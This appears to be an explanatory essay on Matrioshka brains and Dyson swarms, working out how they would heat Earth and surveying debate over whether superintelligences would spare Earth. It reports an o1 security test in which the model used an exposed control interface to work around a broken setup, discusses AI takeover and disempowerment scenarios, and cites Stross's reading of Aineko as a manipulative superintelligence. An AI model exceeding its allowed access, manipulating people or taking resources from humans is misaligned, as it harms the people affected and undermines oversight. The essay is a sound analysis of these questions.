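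A complete shell outside Earth's orbit leaves the sunlight alone and warms Earth from every other direction. Earth loses heat by radiating it to a cold sky, and the shell replaces that sky with a warm wall. If the shell's temperature is *T*ₛ, Earth's radiating temperature becomes

$$T = \left(255^4 + T_s^4\right)^{1/4}$$

The table applies this to black shells at several distances, before any response from clouds or water vapour.

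| Distance of shell | Shell temperature | Earth's radiating temperature | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 AU | 375 K | 394 K | 139 K |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 312 K | 57 K |
| 5 AU | 176 K | 268 K | 13 K |
| 15.5 AU | 100 K | 256.5 K | 1.5 K |

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) studied the same problem for a sphere made of solar panels. He found that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would need temperature control. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the panels would run at around 400 kelvin and could convert at most 25 percent of the sunlight. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, he estimated that a large sphere would warm Earth by 140 kelvin, enough to boil the oceans at today's air pressure.

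His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 AU that covers 22 percent of the sky and turns 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity. It would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin, which he compared to the present course of global warming. Building the swarm from panels about as thick as an ordinary silicon wafer would take 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

The panels' black outer surface radiates heat away from the Sun, which helps keep the warming low. Panels that radiated equally from both faces would warm Earth by about 7 kelvin, by a rough version of the same heat balance. Coatings can't limit the warming this way inside a complete shell. Infrared can't escape from the interior, so even if the inner wall emits poorly, the radiation reflects until it is as intense as it would be between black walls. pv magazine, which interviewed Peters, reported his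 conclusion that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. That is true of his partial swarm, or of a complete shell many times farther out.

Bradbury's design is worse for Earth than a single shell, whether inner or outer. With one shell at 1,000 kelvin inside Earth's orbit and another at 300 kelvin just beyond Mars, Earth would be dark and about 70 °C.

Earth therefore needs a cold sky as well as sunlight, and a brain could provide both by leaving out the shells near Earth's orbit and building one at 15.5 AU. The brain would lose no computing power if its machines worked near the Landauer limit, according to Wright's result about nested shells. But a shell that size and as thick as Bradbury's collectors would have a mass of 1.6 × 10^24 kilograms, and its radiators would probably weigh far more. Venus has about three times the mass of the shell alone. If the radiators used up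 the rest of Venus, the largest remaining supply of rock would be Earth.

### Why a small price might go unpaid

In September 2024 Yudkowsky argued against the idea that people would be safe because sparing them would take few resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies to a claim he had met among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room.

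His answer was that Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion and still won't send a stranger $77. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault could easily afford the $77, but he would need a reason to spend it on a stranger.

Yudkowsky added that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs only 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A mind that cared about people could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system, but a mind that didn't care would have no reason to leave a gap in its swarm for Earth's sunlight, however large the system was. He is right on this narrow point, because the size of the solar system affects only the share of its resources needed to spare Earth.

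The argument also depends on some mind wanting the last half-billionth of the light. Yudkowsky expected commercial pressure to produce such a mind. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also expected that training an AI on increasingly hard problems would make it more tenacious.

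His example was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, the model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test system had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. This shows persistence in an assigned task, but not that the model would have pursued anything more once it had the answer.

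He compared such minds to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn, and said that a version that gave pawns away would be no simpler to build. Commenters offered a good counterexample from Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, often wasted points late in a game it was winning and finished ahead by the smallest possible margin, because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. Go programs trained to maximise the margin reportedly play viciously. Whether a mind would give up the last sliver of sunlight may depend on which kind of goal it has.

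Yudkowsky replied that a complicated mind might have a hundred separate goals, and if just one of them could always benefit from a little more energy, the mind would have a reason to enclose the Sun. That is plausible, but another of those goals might favour sparing Earth.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

The main reply to Yudkowsky was that a superintelligence might care about humans a little. Several commenters pointed to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had argued this in earlier discussions with Nate Soares. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, broadly agreed. If leaving Earth alone means giving up few enough resources, a very weak preference for doing so would be enough.

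How weak depends on what the mind has to give up. The table scales the losses described earlier in this section to Arnault's fortune.

| What the mind gives up | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The light that Earth catches | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | $77 |
| All the light through a gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output | $2.3 million |
| Earth's matter, if the Sun is also raw material | 3 × 10^-6 of the Sun's mass | $510,000 |
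| Earth's matter, if every planet is usable | 0.22% of planetary mass | $380 million |
| Earth's matter, if only rocky planets are usable | 50% of rocky mass | $86 billion |

A mind that set aside a millionth of its resources for human welfare could supply Earth's sunlight about two thousand times over. But a millionth of all planetary mass is only about a two-thousandth of Earth's mass. Slight concern for humans is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a mind to leave Earth its sunlight, but a poor reason to expect it to leave the planet in place.

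One commenter similarly argued that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but that air, food and leaving the ground intact would become expensive in an economy that was turning Earth into a swarm. Another thought that uploading people would be a much cheaper way to act on the same concern than saving the physical Earth.

Arnault was an awkward example because he gives to charity. A commenter put his donations at around $100 million, which would cover any of the first three rows. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses. An earlier version of the argument had used Bill Gates as the example and addressed this objection.

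Commenters then disputed whether humans would be among the chosen causes. One imagined a future GPT-100 answering a plea for Earth by explaining that every earlier model would want a planet too, and that it could study humans with fewer resources in a simulation of 1999. Others replied that humans have a special place in any AI's history because they built the first ones. Humans also already exist and would only be asking to keep what they have, which is easier to grant than a gift.

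Someone else compared Earth to a national park, since people set aside land for wildlife even though they could use it. Earth would be a smaller share of the planets' total mass than nature reserves are of Earth's land. But countries tend to put parks on land of little economic value, and Earth would be the most valuable site in the solar system to a builder short of rock.

A superintelligence that cared about humans in the wrong way could be worse than one that didn't care at all. It might value some distorted version of human life, or keep people as pets. One commenter worried more about outcomes worse than death than about extinction, and objected to people who offered slight concern as reassurance without mentioning those outcomes. Nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate how likely a superintelligence would be to care slightly, or about what. Christiano's side took human kindness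 as some evidence that a mind can develop such concern. Soares was much less hopeful because he thought he understood well enough what shapes an AI's goals.

### Trade and the cost of taking

People might be able to buy their sunlight even from superintelligences that didn't care about them at all. This hope usually rests on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrated the principle with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster. Working alone, Freedonia would need 26 hours of labour and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours, so trade benefits even the country that is better at making both.

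But the calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will be there whatever happens, so it doesn't compare trading with them to taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. To keep its sunlight by trade, humanity would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if humanity could do that, and it is hard to see what the goods would be.

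A commenter who expected AIs to trade peacefully made a better argument, that attacking people might not be worthwhile for an AI. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose more than it gained. People would fight hard against a machine that tried to take their atoms, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Since similar atoms are available elsewhere, even a tiny loss from attacking might exceed the benefit.

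Other commenters answered that sufficiently advanced molecular machines could kill everyone before anyone fought back, so the AIs would lose almost nothing by attacking. They also thought the benefit would be larger, because more energy early on would let a mind send more probes to distant galaxies before cosmic expansion carried those galaxies out of reach. Another commenter doubted that existing laws would protect humans for long. If AIs grew rich peacefully and came to produce everything, humans would live on income from property and taxes. The AIs would then only have to agree among themselves to stop paying, which shouldn't be hard for minds that capable.

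The resources needed to use force also give the builders more reason to leave Earth's matter alone than to leave its sunlight alone. Taking the planet apart means attacking the people on it, whereas the builders could make crops fail without a fight by putting collectors anywhere they like between Earth and the Sun. Humans could threaten to retaliate, but they would need weapons able to reach a swarm around the Sun.

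One commenter suggested a different kind of trade, with superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. An AI that destroyed its makers would look like a bad partner to any alien mind that learned of it, so sparing Earth might be an easy way to build a good reputation. A critic compared this to Pascal's wager. The AI would have to think such aliens likely enough, and interested enough in humans, to be worth planning for. They might be if sparing Earth is the equivalent of Arnault spending $77, but the case is weaker if the AI has to give up a whole planet.

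### Earth's fate in *Accelerando*

In the novel, the builders initially let sunlight reach Earth, but later they come to take its matter. By the 2040s a grey cloud surrounds the Sun, except for a narrow clear belt around the plane of the planets' orbits. Sunlight still reaches Earth through this belt, although Mercury has gone and Venus is next. Later, Earth survives like "a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park".

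The belt wouldn't work quite as Stross describes it. Every object in free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each circuit, so a swarm can't leave that plane empty. But collectors could let the light through by turning edge-on as they crossed.

The protection doesn't last. By the ninth decade of the century, the half-built brain has darkened Earth's sky and plants are dying for lack of "short-wavelength light", as physics predicts for a swarm that absorbs sunlight and re-emits the energy as infrared. The minds responsible, which the humans call the Vile Offspring, are expected to recycle Earth to fill a gap in their shells. A few million people have already moved to Saturn, where they live on continent-sized platforms that hang beneath balloons of hot hydrogen. Saturn is a sensible refuge because it would take a long time to dismantle, but moving there only delays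 the danger, and the people there argue about how far and how fast to run.

In the last chapter, Earth no longer exists, and humans live in artificial habitats around a brown dwarf, a body too small to shine like a star. They live there because the great minds stay close to bright stars.

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a 2025 LessWrong post, uses the book as a detailed picture of a gradual takeoff, in which AI passes from human ability to far beyond it. Many competing powers hold one another in check, and nobody builds a friendly superintelligence strong enough to guarantee anyone's safety. The post calls the story about as optimistic as such a world could plausibly be, but still expresses doubt that humans would survive in it. A single expansionist mind would be enough to threaten even the brown dwarfs.

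A commenter on the post thought a market could overcome the great minds' reluctance to leave their own stars. Even if every trader cared only about the next moment, a trader might buy a contract whose value depended on a slightly later contract, and so on along a chain ending with ownership of a distant star. The star would then have a price today, which would give somebody a reason to send a probe.

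Stross joined the discussion to say that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than the post suggested. By chapter 8, he wrote, most of humanity is dead and the rest are refugees in the far corners of the solar system. He also said that the narrator is Aineko, the Macx family's robot cat. He described Aineko as a manipulative superintelligence that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to handle, and said the survivors in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own purposes.

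The novel is less definite than Stross about how many people die. In Chapter 7 there are about eleven billion people "in various states of life and undeath". In Chapter 8 there are six billion, or sixty billion counting copies and simulations, and most people with physical bodies still live on Earth. Those figures are consistent with enormous losses, but they don't show that most of humanity has died. Stross's reading of the ending is more damaging to the "reasonably nice" view, because it would mean that the flight to the brown dwarf saved nobody. The post's author replied that he had missed or forgotten the point about the narrator.

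### Bradbury's zoos

Bradbury expected a Matrioshka brain to have some elements left over, and suggested that they could support biological zoos. Zoos would use far less material than leaving Earth in place, because nearly all of Earth's mass lies beneath anything alive. Suppose the habitats had as much floor area as Earth's land and sea combined, and used ten tonnes of material per square metre, about the mass of the air above each square metre of Earth. They would need 5 × 10^18 kilograms, less than a millionth of Earth's mass. Lighting them like Earth would take the same half-billionth of the Sun's output that Earth receives now.

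A mind with slight concern for living things and no attachment to places would probably prefer the zoo. It could move the inhabitants, take Earth, and give up about two billionths of the matter in the planets. On Arnault's scale, that is another $325 or so.

The material left over from building a Matrioshka brain might not include enough of the elements life needs. Hydrogen would be abundant, but living things also need carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, which Bradbury wanted for his carbides, nitrides and oxides. They need only small amounts, however. All the life on Earth contains roughly 5 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon, about half a millionth of the mass of his solar collectors, so a brain could stock a zoo with negligible loss of material.
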